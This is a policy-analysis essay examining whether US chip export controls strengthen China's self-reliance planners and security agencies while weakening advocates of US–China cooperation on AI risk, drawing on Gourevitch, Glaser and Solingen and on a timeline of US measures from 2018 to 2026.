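# How US hostility shifts power inside China's AI policy bureaucracy

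## China's AI agencies, Xi's security doctrine and US pressure

Since 2018 the United States has used tariffs, blacklists and export controls to slow China's rise in advanced technology. Since October 2022 the main target has been the chips that companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI). Washington aimed these measures at Chinese firms and the Chinese military, but many analysts believe they also strengthen the security services and advocates of technological self-reliance within the Chinese government, and weaken the scientists and officials who want to work with foreigners on the dangers of AI. Political scientists call this second-image-reversed reasoning because it explains a country's domestic politics by outside pressure, rather than its foreign policy by domestic politics.

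The claim has three parts, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that US pressure strengthens the push for self-reliance, and with it the planners, industrial ministries and domestic chip firms that gain when China replaces foreign technology. The second is that it strengthens the bodies responsible for state, public and information security. The third is that it weakens cooperation on risk, along with the scientists, policy scholars and diplomats who favour it. These groups can be called camps in the sense that the members of each have similar interests, but nobody has shown that they meet or coordinate.

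Any one of the three parts could be true without the other two. Beijing could pour money into domestic chips without giving its spies more say over AI, or give them more say and still send scientists to talk with Americans. The part about self-reliance is the easiest to support. According to *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the controls clearly accelerated China's drive to make its own chips. The same analysis describes that drive as long-standing, so the controls cannot have started it.

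### Who makes AI policy

The formal structure of the Chinese government is public, but outsiders mostly can't see who wins the arguments inside it. Matt Sheehan mapped the AI bureaucracy in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, after the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. He warns that the bureaucracy's turf wars are "really hard to understand from the outside" and that parts of his account are informed speculation. Claims about which agencies gain or lose from US pressure are even less certain, because no outsider has watched the agencies lobby and the claims are inferred from each agency's job.

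China has two hierarchies, the Communist Party and the state, and the Party ranks higher. Ministries belong to the State Council, which is roughly a cabinet. Party commissions rank above the ministries and each set policy for a whole field, often using a ministry or agency as their office. According to Sheehan, ministries and agencies write almost all the binding rules on AI, while the commissions give political direction and approval and rarely get into the detail.

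The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has led the drafting of those rules. It regulates online content, data and AI services, and it is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Developers must register with it and test their models before release. For most of its time regulating AI, the CAC has worried about what it calls content security, which means keeping chatbots and news feeds within existing limits on political speech. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out. US hostility ought to help an agency like this, because it makes foreign technology look more dangerous. But fear of falling behind the Americans works against it, since one quick way to help Chinese developers is to regulate them less.

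The CAC is part of the security apparatus, but it also does a good part of China's official work on severe AI risks. Sheehan reports that over roughly the past two years, the agency and its subordinate bodies have taken up cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of AI agents, and that in September 2025 two of those bodies published a framework that covers loss of human control over AI. The CAC does this work domestically and has little experience dealing with foreign officials. A stronger CAC might therefore reduce China's cooperation with Americans without reducing its attention to these risks.

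The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, has a large say over public money. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, though Beijing never announced this and Sheehan cannot say how the coordination works. The NDRC also leads the State Council's AI+ plan to spread AI through the economy, and Asia Society mentions a reported leading group on semiconductors with its office there. Few agencies, if any, have more to gain from US chip controls, because each new restriction strengthens the case for planning, subsidy and domestic supply. Yet people in the field told Sheehan that the NDRC also oversees CnAISDA, the network of institutions that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, so this agency also has ties to both camps.

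The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses of AI and much of the standard-setting and testing. US export controls give it a reason to push Chinese hardware into factories and state offices, but they also deny better foreign chips to the firms it looks after, so its short-run interest is mixed. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) advises the leadership on where science is heading, funds large projects and plans how to break through "chokepoint" technologies, for which China depends on foreign suppliers. Since 2023 it has also served as the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission. Each US restriction adds to its chokepoint work, but US hostility would probably shrink its role in scientific exchange.

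Two ministries do most of the state's policing and intelligence work. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) runs intelligence and counter-intelligence and takes part in testing AI for cyber vulnerabilities. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) runs the police, enforces network security in companies, and has co-signed major AI regulations. Both gain power when leaders come to see AI as a field of espionage and sabotage. The MSS has the clearer stake because catching foreign agents is already its job.

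The military works through its own channel. The Asia Society describes groups under the Central Military Commission, dating from 2018, that watch for commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users. Hostility from Washington helps the armed forces argue for resources, but US chip controls make it harder for them to buy the computing power they want.

The two ministries that foreigners meet most often are the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) and the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). The MFA represents China in AI talks, and its arms control department now coordinates AI matters within the ministry. The MFA loses a role when talks with Washington stop, but confrontation also gives it other work, such as winning support for the World AI Cooperation Organization that China wants to host in Shanghai. MOFCOM manages China's export controls and other trade tools. Confrontation gives it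 occasions to use them, but in sensitive cases the NDRC can intervene and override it.

Under Xi, senior leaders share responsibility for AI policy. Cai Qi, his chief of staff and fifth in the Party's ranking, chairs the cyberspace commission above the CAC, a post Xi used to hold, and also has a position in the Central National Security Commission. Ding Xuexiang, who ranks sixth, chairs the science and technology commission and formally oversees the NDRC. Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier, oversees MIIT and the state's industrial assets, which gives him influence over whether state bodies may buy foreign AI chips. On paper, Cai gains when AI is treated as a security issue, while Ding and Zhang gain from a push for self-reliance.

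He Lifeng, another vice premier, is harder to place in one camp. He used to run the NDRC and his protégé runs it now, which ties him to the planners. But he also leads the trade negotiations with the United States, and that job depends on keeping a working relationship with Washington.

### Bargaining ministries and the expertise-authority gap

Power can shift between agencies only if they have some to begin with. The classic argument that China's agencies do is fragmented authoritarianism, which Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg developed in the 1980s from studies of Chinese energy projects. They argued that below the top leaders, authority is split among ministries and provinces of similar rank, none of which can give orders to the others. A policy moves forward when the bodies concerned reach a bargain or somebody senior enough imposes one, so the result is often a compromise.

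AI regulation fits this fairly well. Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traced how the CAC drafted its rules with experts from think tanks under other ministries, then brought those ministries in as co-signatories so they would support and enforce the rules. Hipolito Calero, writing for a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the 2023 measures on generative AI gave tasks to eight departments, including the education and the radio and television departments. Sheehan saw little sign that Xi had managed the details. In a 2018 speech Xi asked for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, and officials worked out what that meant. This describes the situation in 2023, and AI has since become far more important to the leadership.

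Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, describes a more centralised system. She argues that experts can advise and citizens can complain, but neither can become an independent source of pressure on the state, so Beijing enters negotiations with a more unified position than Washington does. Most of her evidence concerns people outside the government, such as a law professor whose posts the censors deleted, company founders who avoid large questions, and advocacy groups that no longer exist. This evidence is compatible with hard bargaining among ministries.

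China's political system limits how power could shift between agencies. A Chinese scientist who loses an argument about cooperation cannot go to court or organise a campaign, so he needs a patron inside the system. Where Xi takes a personal interest, agencies compete over what he will approve, so US pressure might work mainly by changing his mind, which would then affect which agencies gain or lose power.

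Asia Society describes a further weakness, which it calls the expertise-authority gap. In both the US and China, the people who can evaluate the most advanced AI models are not the ones with the authority to act on the findings. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies and cannot stop a release. In China, institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory have technical skill but no power to set national-security priorities, while the security services and planners have power but no specialised body for judging frontier models.

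The MFA is especially weak. It lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the CAC or the NDRC, and it relies on outside scholars, many of them at Tsinghua University. Similarly, Sheehan noticed that the Chinese best placed to deal with Americans often "don’t hold real power within the system."

If the scientists and diplomats had little power before US pressure began, their weakness today is not evidence that the pressure caused it. Supporting the claim about cooperation would require evidence that they lost something they once had, such as a post, a budget or regular access to a leader.

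### The overall national security concept

Xi's security doctrine is older than the US measures. The Party decided to create the Central National Security Commission in November 2013, and at the commission's first meeting, in April 2014, Xi announced the "overall national security concept". He listed eleven fields of security, including the economy, culture, science and technology, and information, as well as territory and the military. Political security, which in practice means the Party's hold on power, is the foundation of the rest. The National Security Law of 2015 put the doctrine into statute, and officials have since added more fields, including data and AI.

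Xi chairs the commission, which publishes very little. Outsiders can read the doctrine but can seldom see the commission apply it, which makes claims about the security apparatus hard to check.

Because Beijing's concept of national security covers chips, data and AI models, a security body can claim a say over a chip purchase, a research visit or the sale of a company without asking for new authority. The Chinese word *anquan* makes this easier still because it means both safety and security. It covers both a chatbot that insults the Party and a model that escapes its operators' control. Wang holds that ideological control and regime security are central to what Beijing means by AI safety. The 2025 framework from the CAC's subordinate bodies suggests that the technical sense of safety also has official standing.

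The doctrine is paired with a second formula, that China must coordinate development and security. Xi argued in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security is the condition of development, and the formula has been prominent in five-year planning since 2020. It has no rule for cases where the two conflict, so officials can quote it both to support buying Nvidia's chips, because Chinese AI needs computing power now, and to support keeping them out, because Washington can cut off the supply.

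Foreign pressure could thus tip decisions toward security or development without changing the doctrine. A blacklisting makes dependence on American suppliers look like a security problem, while a widening gap with American models makes heavy regulation look like a development problem. The doctrine predates the trade war by four years, so US measures since 2018 cannot have created it. They may have changed how often the security side wins, though that is harder to measure.

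### US measures since 2018

Before 2018, American firms could sell China a wide range of semiconductor products and services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The first Trump administration changed this by imposing tariffs and cutting off individual companies. *FILE 301-A · CHIP CONTROLS* dates the ban on sales to the telecoms maker ZTE to April 2018 and the first tariffs to that July. It is an anonymous chronology and a weak source, but these dates are familiar. The longer-lasting measure was the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence. Huawei was added in 2019, and *US Restrictions Timeline*, an appendix to an academic article, records that the chip manufacturer SMIC was added in December 2020. By September 2025 the list held about 1,100 Chinese entities, according to Reuters'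 *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*.

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, began to require licences to sell China advanced AI chips or the equipment that makes them. These controls covered the whole country instead of named firms. The Bureau extended them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). One aim, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, was to "choke off China’s access to the future of AI". Nvidia had been selling China two weaker chips, the A800 and H800. When the 2023 update restricted those, Nvidia sold China the even weaker H20. In April 2025 Washington required a licence for the H20, and in July Nvidia's chief executive said that deliveries would resume (Caixin Global, 2025).

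The second Trump administration has alternated between tightening and easing restrictions on China within months. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. The rule caps shipments of each chip to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to US users.

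Washington has also delayed its Affiliates Rule, which would extend the Entity List's restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed firms. The latest delay, described in the National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule*, runs to 10 January 2027, the day the US–China trade truce is due to expire.

Meanwhile, the Commerce Department turned to Chinese companies operating abroad. Guidance of 31 May 2026, which the trade lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) summarise, confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered firms wherever those firms are. The rule of 16 November 2026 targeted Chinese companies' practice of renting computing power from data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand without importing any chips.

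Under the rule described in The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a standard measure of computing speed. By Nvidia's published figures, that is roughly 750 of its H100 chips, a small cluster for training a frontier model. Data centres that already sell such access have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with some exceptions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

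| Date | US measure | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–July 2018 | Ban on sales to ZTE; first tariffs, 25% on $34 billion of Chinese goods | Tighter | *FILE 301-A · CHIP CONTROLS* |
| May 2019 | Huawei goes onto the Entity List | Tighter | Congressional Research Service |
| December 2020 | SMIC and dozens of other firms go onto the list | Tighter | *US Restrictions Timeline* |
| October 2022 | Country-wide controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter | Bureau of Industry and Security |
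| October 2023 | Wider controls, covering the A800 and H800 | Tighter | Caixin Global |
| December 2024 | 140 more entities, in China and three other Asian countries, go onto the list | Tighter | CSIS |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that Washington dropped in May | Tighter on paper | National Law Review |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter | Caixin Global |
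| July 2025 | Nvidia says H20 deliveries will resume | Looser | Caixin Global |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Tighter | Reuters |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule, later extended | Looser | National Law Review |
| December 2025 | Trump announces permission for H200 sales | Looser | Congressional Research Service |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of certain chip exports | Looser | Bureau of Industry and Security |
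| May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese-headquartered firms abroad | Tighter | Rosenbaum and Levitt |
| November 2026 | Controls on chips in overseas data centres | Tighter | National Law Review |

The November rule came out just as Trump began his trip to see Xi. The news report *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) says he often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology before such meetings. Three days after the rule came out, the two men were holding hands in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. "US hostility" is therefore a rough label, because hostility rises and falls, sometimes within a week, and can be high over chips while low between the leaders.

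This unevenness helps test the claim. If US pressure strengthens a camp in Beijing, easing the pressure should weaken that camp, or at least stop its gains. But if Chinese officials regard every relaxation as temporary, the agencies that gained from the pressure could keep their gains after Washington eases off, and a single restriction might have effects for years.

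## How foreign hostility can shift power inside a government

How long an agency keeps what it gained from foreign pressure depends on how the pressure helped it. Political scientists have described several ways foreign pressure can help an agency, mostly using European and Soviet history. They take their vocabulary from Kenneth Waltz.

### Waltz's three images and Gourevitch's reversal

In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Waltz sorted explanations of war into three "images". The first image explains war by human nature and the character of leaders. The second explains it by how states are organised internally; one example is the argument that dictators start wars to distract their subjects. The third explains it by the international system, in which no authority stands above states and each must protect itself. In the second image, domestic politics is the cause and foreign policy is the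 effect.

In *The second image reversed* (1978), Peter Gourevitch argued that scholars had neglected how international forces shape domestic politics. War and trade, he wrote, help determine what kind of regime a country has and which groups dominate it. The claim about Chinese AI is about which groups dominate, since few people expect chip controls to change the regime.

His main example for war is the contrast between England and Prussia. Because of the Channel, England didn't need a standing army, and a navy is hard to use against one's own people, so constitutional government could develop. Prussia lay on an open plain without natural borders. In the seventeenth century its ruler persuaded the Estates, the country's representative assemblies, to let him form a standing army with its own finances and no parliamentary supervision. Constant danger then kept the army and the Crown more influential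 than they would otherwise have been.

His trade example is less consistent, because the same shock helped different groups in different countries. After 1873, grain and manufactured goods prices collapsed around the world. In Germany and France, landowners and industrialists won high tariffs, which let the old elites keep their position. In Britain, cheap grain imports weakened the landed aristocracy and sped up democratisation.

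Gourevitch concluded that outside pressure almost never determines the outcome. Prussia and Poland were about equally exposed to invasion, yet Prussia built a powerful military state while Poland's government stayed so weak that its neighbours partitioned the country. He argued that a country has some choice about how to respond unless it is occupied, and that explaining the choice requires finding out who wanted which response and how they won. A list of US export controls followed by a list of Chinese policies does not show who wanted those policies or how they prevailed.

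Gourevitch also pointed out that it is easy to mistake a symptom for a cause. After the Second World War, the United States turned from protection to free trade while power moved from Congress to the president. Some scholars thought the shift in power had caused the change in trade policy. He suspected that both happened because many American businesses had come to want free trade. Similarly, China's planners may have gained authority over AI, and China may have spent more on domestic chips, simply because ChatGPT convinced the leadership that AI mattered.

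### Hardliners, moderates and coalitions

Charles Glaser's *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992) brought domestic politics into an older argument about how states react to threats. Robert Jervis had set out two models in 1976. In the spiral model, the adversary is insecure and mainly wants safety, so an arms build-up frightens it into building up too. In the deterrence model, the adversary is greedy, meaning it wants to expand for reasons other than safety. It knows the other side threatens nobody, and it sees concessions as weakness. Under these models, a state should reassure an insecure adversary and be firm with a greedy one.

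Glaser added the case of a state that is both greedy and insecure. Such a state needs deterring, but the threats that deter it can also make it more frightened and more dangerous. He also stopped treating the adversary as a unified actor. Earlier accounts had mostly assumed that threats work through learning, with leaders revising their view of the other side. Glaser proposed that another state's policy can instead shift the domestic balance of power between hardliners and moderates, even if neither group changes its beliefs. Jack Snyder had applied similar reasoning to the Soviet Union in 1989.

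A tougher Chinese policy after a US measure is consistent with both of the explanations Glaser distinguishes. If Xi has learned to distrust Washington, the same officials and agencies could stay in place and carry out the harder policy. If power has shifted, some of them should have gained influence at the expense of others.

Someone could accept that export controls help Beijing's hardliners and still support the controls. Glaser acknowledged in 1992 that competition may bring military benefits that outweigh the political harm it does. The policy advice also depends on China's motives. In *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024), the standard prescription for a greedy China is to strengthen US military advantages, show resolve and weaken China economically, while an insecure China presents Washington with a security dilemma, in which steps to protect one side threaten the other.

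In *Regional Orders at Century's Dawn* (1998), Etel Solingen divided ruling coalitions by their interests in the world economy. Outward-looking coalitions bring together exporters, bankers and officials who need foreign markets, capital and technology. They prefer calm relations abroad because conflict scares off investors and raises military spending. Inward-looking coalitions draw support from protected industries, state enterprises, the military and its suppliers, and nationalist movements. They can tolerate foreign tension, and often benefit from it, because it justifies protection and large security budgets. Each kind of coalition also helps its counterpart across the border, so two inward-looking governments give each other reasons to stay inward-looking.

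When the United States cuts off technology, an outward-looking coalition in China can deliver less to its members. Under Solingen's scheme, we would therefore expect all three parts of the claim to hold at once. But the scheme puts protected industry and the security services in the same coalition, and in Chinese AI their interests often diverge.

### How pressure can help hardliners

Hostile acts make hardliners look like good forecasters. Suppose one Chinese official warned in 2017 that Washington would eventually cut off advanced chips, and another replied that American firms earned too much in China for that to happen. By the end of 2022 the first looks right, and colleagues may start to trust him on other subjects, including American offers to talk about AI safety. He gets less credit if they blame the controls on China's own conduct rather than on American intentions. Survey experiments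 can show whether ordinary citizens reason this way, but officials may reason differently.

Governments also reassign budgets and mandates in response to foreign threats. Prussia's army is a military example, and Gourevitch took an industrial one from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. Gerschenkron argued that the later a country industrialises, the more capital it needs to enter the competition, and the more it depends on banks and the state to organise the effort. Advanced chipmaking is very expensive to enter, so a government that has lost its foreign suppliers has good reason to let state planners organise the industry. In 2023 the Berlin research institute MERICS described a Chinese infrastructure project to organise scarce computing resources and attributed it partly to US chip controls. The offices and companies that benefit from such a project will defend it, so these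 gains can outlast the foreign pressure.

Hostility between countries can make foreign contacts a liability. Gourevitch mentions that Americans used the rivalry with the Soviet Union to justify purges of leftists in unions, universities and government, and that Soviet leaders used it to control dissidents. The effects can also be milder. When relations worsen, a Chinese researcher's joint paper with an American laboratory goes from being an achievement to being a possible leak. His superior can avoid trouble by refusing his next trip, or the researcher can avoid it by not asking to go. Outsiders will miss most of this because there is no record of trips that nobody requests.

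Foreign hostility can also weaken the case for cooperation. An official who argues for talks with Washington has to say what China will get from them. He might promise better access to technology, or at least some American restraint. If Washington imposes new restrictions during the talks, his opponents can ask what the talks have achieved. He could answer that both countries gain if neither loses control of its AI systems, whatever happens to chip sales. That is a reasonable answer, but to accept it, his colleagues would have to give a distant danger more weight than a loss they can see now.

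Losing access to foreign suppliers can make companies change sides. A Chinese AI developer that can buy Nvidia chips has a strong reason to oppose rules that would force it onto slower domestic ones. Once it can't buy them, it has less reason to oppose those rules, and after paying engineers to rewrite its software for Chinese chips, it would rather its competitors did the same. The trade publication The Cipher Brief reports that Chinese businesses turned to domestic workarounds after October 2022. This mechanism should be the easiest to reverse. If the developer can buy American chips again before it has finished moving, it will probably go back to opposing the domestic chipmakers.

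### How pressure can fail to help them

Foreign pressure can weaken hardliners by showing the harm their policies do. Napoleon's defeat of Prussia helped reformers, who opened the army to new people and rewarded merit. A Chinese official who insisted that the country could do without American chips will lose credibility if domestic ones disappoint. Critics might also say that Beijing brought the export controls on itself. Glaser thought moderates could win with this argument only for a while, unless the rival country soon responded to their restraint with its own. In China, moderates would also have to make the argument privately, to superiors who may have approved the policy being criticized.

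Concessions can also help hardliners, as the deterrence model would predict. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that Washington sought a truce over technology because Beijing's controls on rare earths had frightened it. Any Chinese official who had recommended using rare earths as a weapon could then claim that toughness works. Whether a concession weakens hardliners may therefore depend on why Washington made it.

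The theory may also explain less if Xi makes the important decisions himself, because agencies might have little power to gain or lose. US pressure would then work mainly through Glaser's other channel, learning. But even a dictator has to rely on somebody, and Gourevitch argued that state coercion always needs backing, if only from the secret police.

In 2018 the security services may already have been able to block anything they disliked, in which case US pressure could hardly have strengthened them.

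### The argument over China and AI

Most of the published argument is about self-reliance. Charles Sun argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (2026) that tighter controls strengthen China's incentives to pursue AI because they deepen the dependence that drives that pursuit. Daniel Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington, worries that the controls could speed up the development of permanent alternatives to American products. He argues that the United States leads in technology because the rest of the world wanted what its companies made. The Cipher Brief goes furthest, describing a parallel Chinese ecosystem totally independent of Western influence. That description is hard to reconcile with Chinese companies' efforts to rent American chips in Malaysia and Thailand.

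Some opponents deny that US policy drives the process at all. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, argues in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that Xi's call for self-reliance predates the chip controls and is not a response to them. In *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, the Heritage Foundation argues that China has spent over $150 billion on its own semiconductor industry since 2014, and that selling it more advanced chips would not meaningfully slow the effort. Perry World House rejects the choice between dependence and self-reliance, believing that Beijing wants to keep buying high-end American chips while it builds its own industry.

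These positions conflict less than their authors suggest, because controls can speed up an effort they did not start. The main disagreement is about what China would have done if it could have kept buying freely. FDD and Heritage expect roughly the same effort, while Sun and Castro expect a weaker one, presumably because Chinese companies would have kept buying the better product. How Chinese companies behave when American chips return to the market is direct evidence on this question.

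The technology analyst Paul Triolo takes a middle position in an essay for Asia Society. He defends export controls as a tool but wants clearer definitions, thresholds that keep up with the industry and better coordination. If the backlash comes mainly from controls that reach too many companies, narrower controls might keep much of the benefit without turning so many firms against American suppliers.

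Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua University scholar of AI governance and international security, writes in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that foreign controls are constraining China's usual ways of acquiring technology and accelerating its efforts to innovate at home. She adds that treating AI as a security matter complicates international cooperation but makes dialogue more urgent in areas such as military AI. If Chinese leaders agree with her, hostility could give advocates of dialogue more work. Xiao has reason to hope for this, because she holds senior posts at two Tsinghua institutes that could do some of that work.

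Another dispute is over how Americans justify the controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the AI Diffusion Framework, Biden's worldwide licensing scheme, to the argument for controlling AI by controlling computing power. Some supporters therefore describe export controls as AI safety. Zilan Qian objects that this label hinders the cause of AI safety in China, according to Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to her post. If she is right, a Chinese scientist who uses the word "safety" may sound as though he is defending American export controls. The reply argues that the controls are a safety measure and that their supporters need to learn how to talk about them.

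Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, analyse whole countries. They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but think it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold. A race would make it much harder for the two governments to cooperate on safety research and would encourage secrecy. This could happen even if Chinese scientists kept the same influence, so a fall in cooperation is poor evidence on its own that the people who favour it have lost power.

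Some evidence also complicates the third part of the claim, because it doesn't fit a simple account in which US hostility silences advocates of cooperation. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, appeared in February 2025, more than two years after the first country-wide chip controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says China has begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks and the need for international coordination. The advocates of cooperation might still have gone further without US pressure.

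Hardly any of these arguments deal with the police or the intelligence services, so the case that US pressure strengthens these agencies rests mostly on general theory.

### When self-reliance and security control conflict

Planners and security officials agree on some things. Both benefit when a state office replaces American hardware with Chinese hardware, so such a purchase is weak evidence of which camp is gaining power.

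Development officials and security officials disagree about people and openness. To catch up in AI, China needs to send its researchers to foreign conferences, recruit Chinese engineers home from California and learn from foreign work. A security officer sees each of these as a way for secrets to leak. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it, can win Chinese technology users around the world, but gives up control over who uses the model and for what.

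Another case is the sale of a promising start-up to a foreign buyer. If the state blocks the sale, the technology stays at home, which should please both camps. But founders and investors who fear they can never sell may start the next company in Singapore. And as long as domestic chips are worse than American ones, banning American chips on security grounds slows the developers that the planners hope will lead the world.

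When security officials win one of these conflicts and the result visibly sets back Chinese technology, that supports the second part of the claim and counts somewhat against the first. When planners let companies buy foreign chips despite security objections, the reverse is true.

### What each part of the claim predicts

The mechanisms imply different things for each camp.

| What to look at | Pressure strengthens self-reliance | Pressure strengthens the security apparatus | Pressure weakens cooperation on risk |
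|---|---|---|---|
| Mandates | Planners and industrial ministries gain a say over which chips companies buy | Security bodies gain a say over research, data or company sales that others used to decide | Scientists and diplomats lose a role in AI policy that they once had |
| Money | Subsidies for chips and computing grow faster than those for technologies Washington left alone | Security bodies take a growing share of AI spending | Exchanges and joint safety research lose funds |
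| Appointments | People from planning and the chip industry get AI posts | People with police or intelligence careers get AI posts | Advocates of foreign contact, or their patrons, lose posts |
| Access for experts | Chip engineers and industrial planners see leaders more often | Officials screen or restrict experts' foreign contacts | Scientists who favour cooperation see leaders and foreigners less often |
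| When pressure eases | Companies return to American chips and the domestic drive slows | Security bodies lift restrictions, or at least stop adding them | Talks, visits and joint work resume |

The row on money includes a comparison because spending on AI has risen everywhere, and China's chip budget could well have grown even without US restrictions. American policy becomes a better explanation if the budget grew mainly for the products that the United States cut off, and soon after it did so. Similarly, Beijing would have needed more AI regulators after ChatGPT in any case, so a new mandate is weaker evidence than one that an agency takes from another.

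Appointments are public, but they are ambiguous evidence of influence. Chinese officials often move between fields, and Xi may promote a former planner because he trusts him. Access to leaders would be better evidence, but outsiders usually learn about it only when state media report a meeting or a scientist describes one.

The third column concerns work with foreigners, so new domestic safety standards in China are not evidence against it.

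The last row is the hardest to interpret. After a relaxation, companies that have not yet rebuilt their software would probably return quickly to American chips, while agencies would probably try to keep their new budgets and staff. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent US policy on chip exports "inconsistent and mercurial", which gives Chinese officials another reason not to dismantle anything. If self-reliance weakens after a relaxation, that is good evidence that pressure had been sustaining it. If it continues, Heritage may be right that pressure never mattered much, or the earlier pressure may have had a lasting effect.

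### How much one event should count

By Bayes' theorem, the strength of such evidence depends on how much more likely an event is if the claim is true than if it is false. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that US pressure strengthens the security apparatus. A few months after a new round of export controls, Beijing opens an office for AI security. She judges that the probability of this was 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, since a government that worries about AI might open such an office anyway. Her new estimate is

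(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.60, or 60%.

The event fits the claim, but it has barely moved her. Now suppose instead that the security services take over a decision that the science ministry had guarded for years, and that a leaked document gives the US controls as the reason. She puts the probability of this at 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. The calculation becomes

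(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.83, or 83%.

The second event was less likely than the first even if the claim is true. It is stronger evidence for the claim because it would have been very unlikely if the claim were false.

The analyst would need four events of the weaker kind to reach the same confidence, and they would have to be independent of one another, which in Beijing they often aren't. One decision by Xi to take AI more seriously could produce a new office, a bigger budget, a new law and a promotion within a year. An analyst who counts these as four separate confirmations will be far too confident.

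Hearing nothing about the takeover is also evidence. If she were sure that it had not happened, her estimate would fall from 50% to 36%. But if outsiders would hear about only half of such takeovers, hearing nothing would lower her estimate only to 44%.

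## What official documents show about timing and motive

Official documents are dated, so they are good evidence of the order of events, though weaker evidence of motive. Beijing's campaign to make its own chips began at least twelve years before the ban on sales to ZTE, but US measures may still have made it larger, faster or more popular with the Chinese companies that had to take part.

### The record before 2018

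In 2006 the State Council published a fifteen-year plan for science and technology. Its drafters argued that China could not buy truly core technologies in fields vital to its economy and security. They wanted to cut dependence on foreign technology to below 30% by 2020. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* traces the explicit call for self-sufficiency in semiconductors to this plan. The plan also launched state "mega projects" to pursue that goal. The science ministry, MOST, was the main beneficiary. The drafters treated dependence as a general weakness and did not present the plan as a response to American restrictions.

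Large-scale funding began in 2014, when the government created the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, under the industry and finance ministries. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round and bought stakes in Chinese chip companies and their suppliers.

Made in China 2025, an industrial plan of May 2015, gave MIIT the leading role in upgrading manufacturing. A technical roadmap followed in September. According to CSIS, it called for Chinese firms to supply half of certain older kinds of chipmaking equipment by 2020 and to build their own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines by 2030. These machines print the finest chip patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The roadmap gives domestic demand, greater self-sufficiency, national security and a larger share of strategic markets as reasons for developing the industry,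 but not foreign sanctions.

Any say that China's security bodies may now have over technology comes partly from the National Security Law of July 2015, passed three years before the trade war. The law made "independently controllable" core technology a legal aim and provided for security reviews of foreign investment and key technologies. It also gave the Party's central security leadership, in practice the Central National Security Commission, the job of coordinating national security work. The law mentions infiltration and sabotage by foreign forces but names no country.

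The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. It described AI as a new focus of international competition and noted that other major countries treated it as a matter of national security. It also expressed concern about China falling behind and about its weakness in high-end chips. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) housed the office that would implement the plan. The plan addressed AI risk among the supporting measures for development, which included a system to supervise and assess AI safety.

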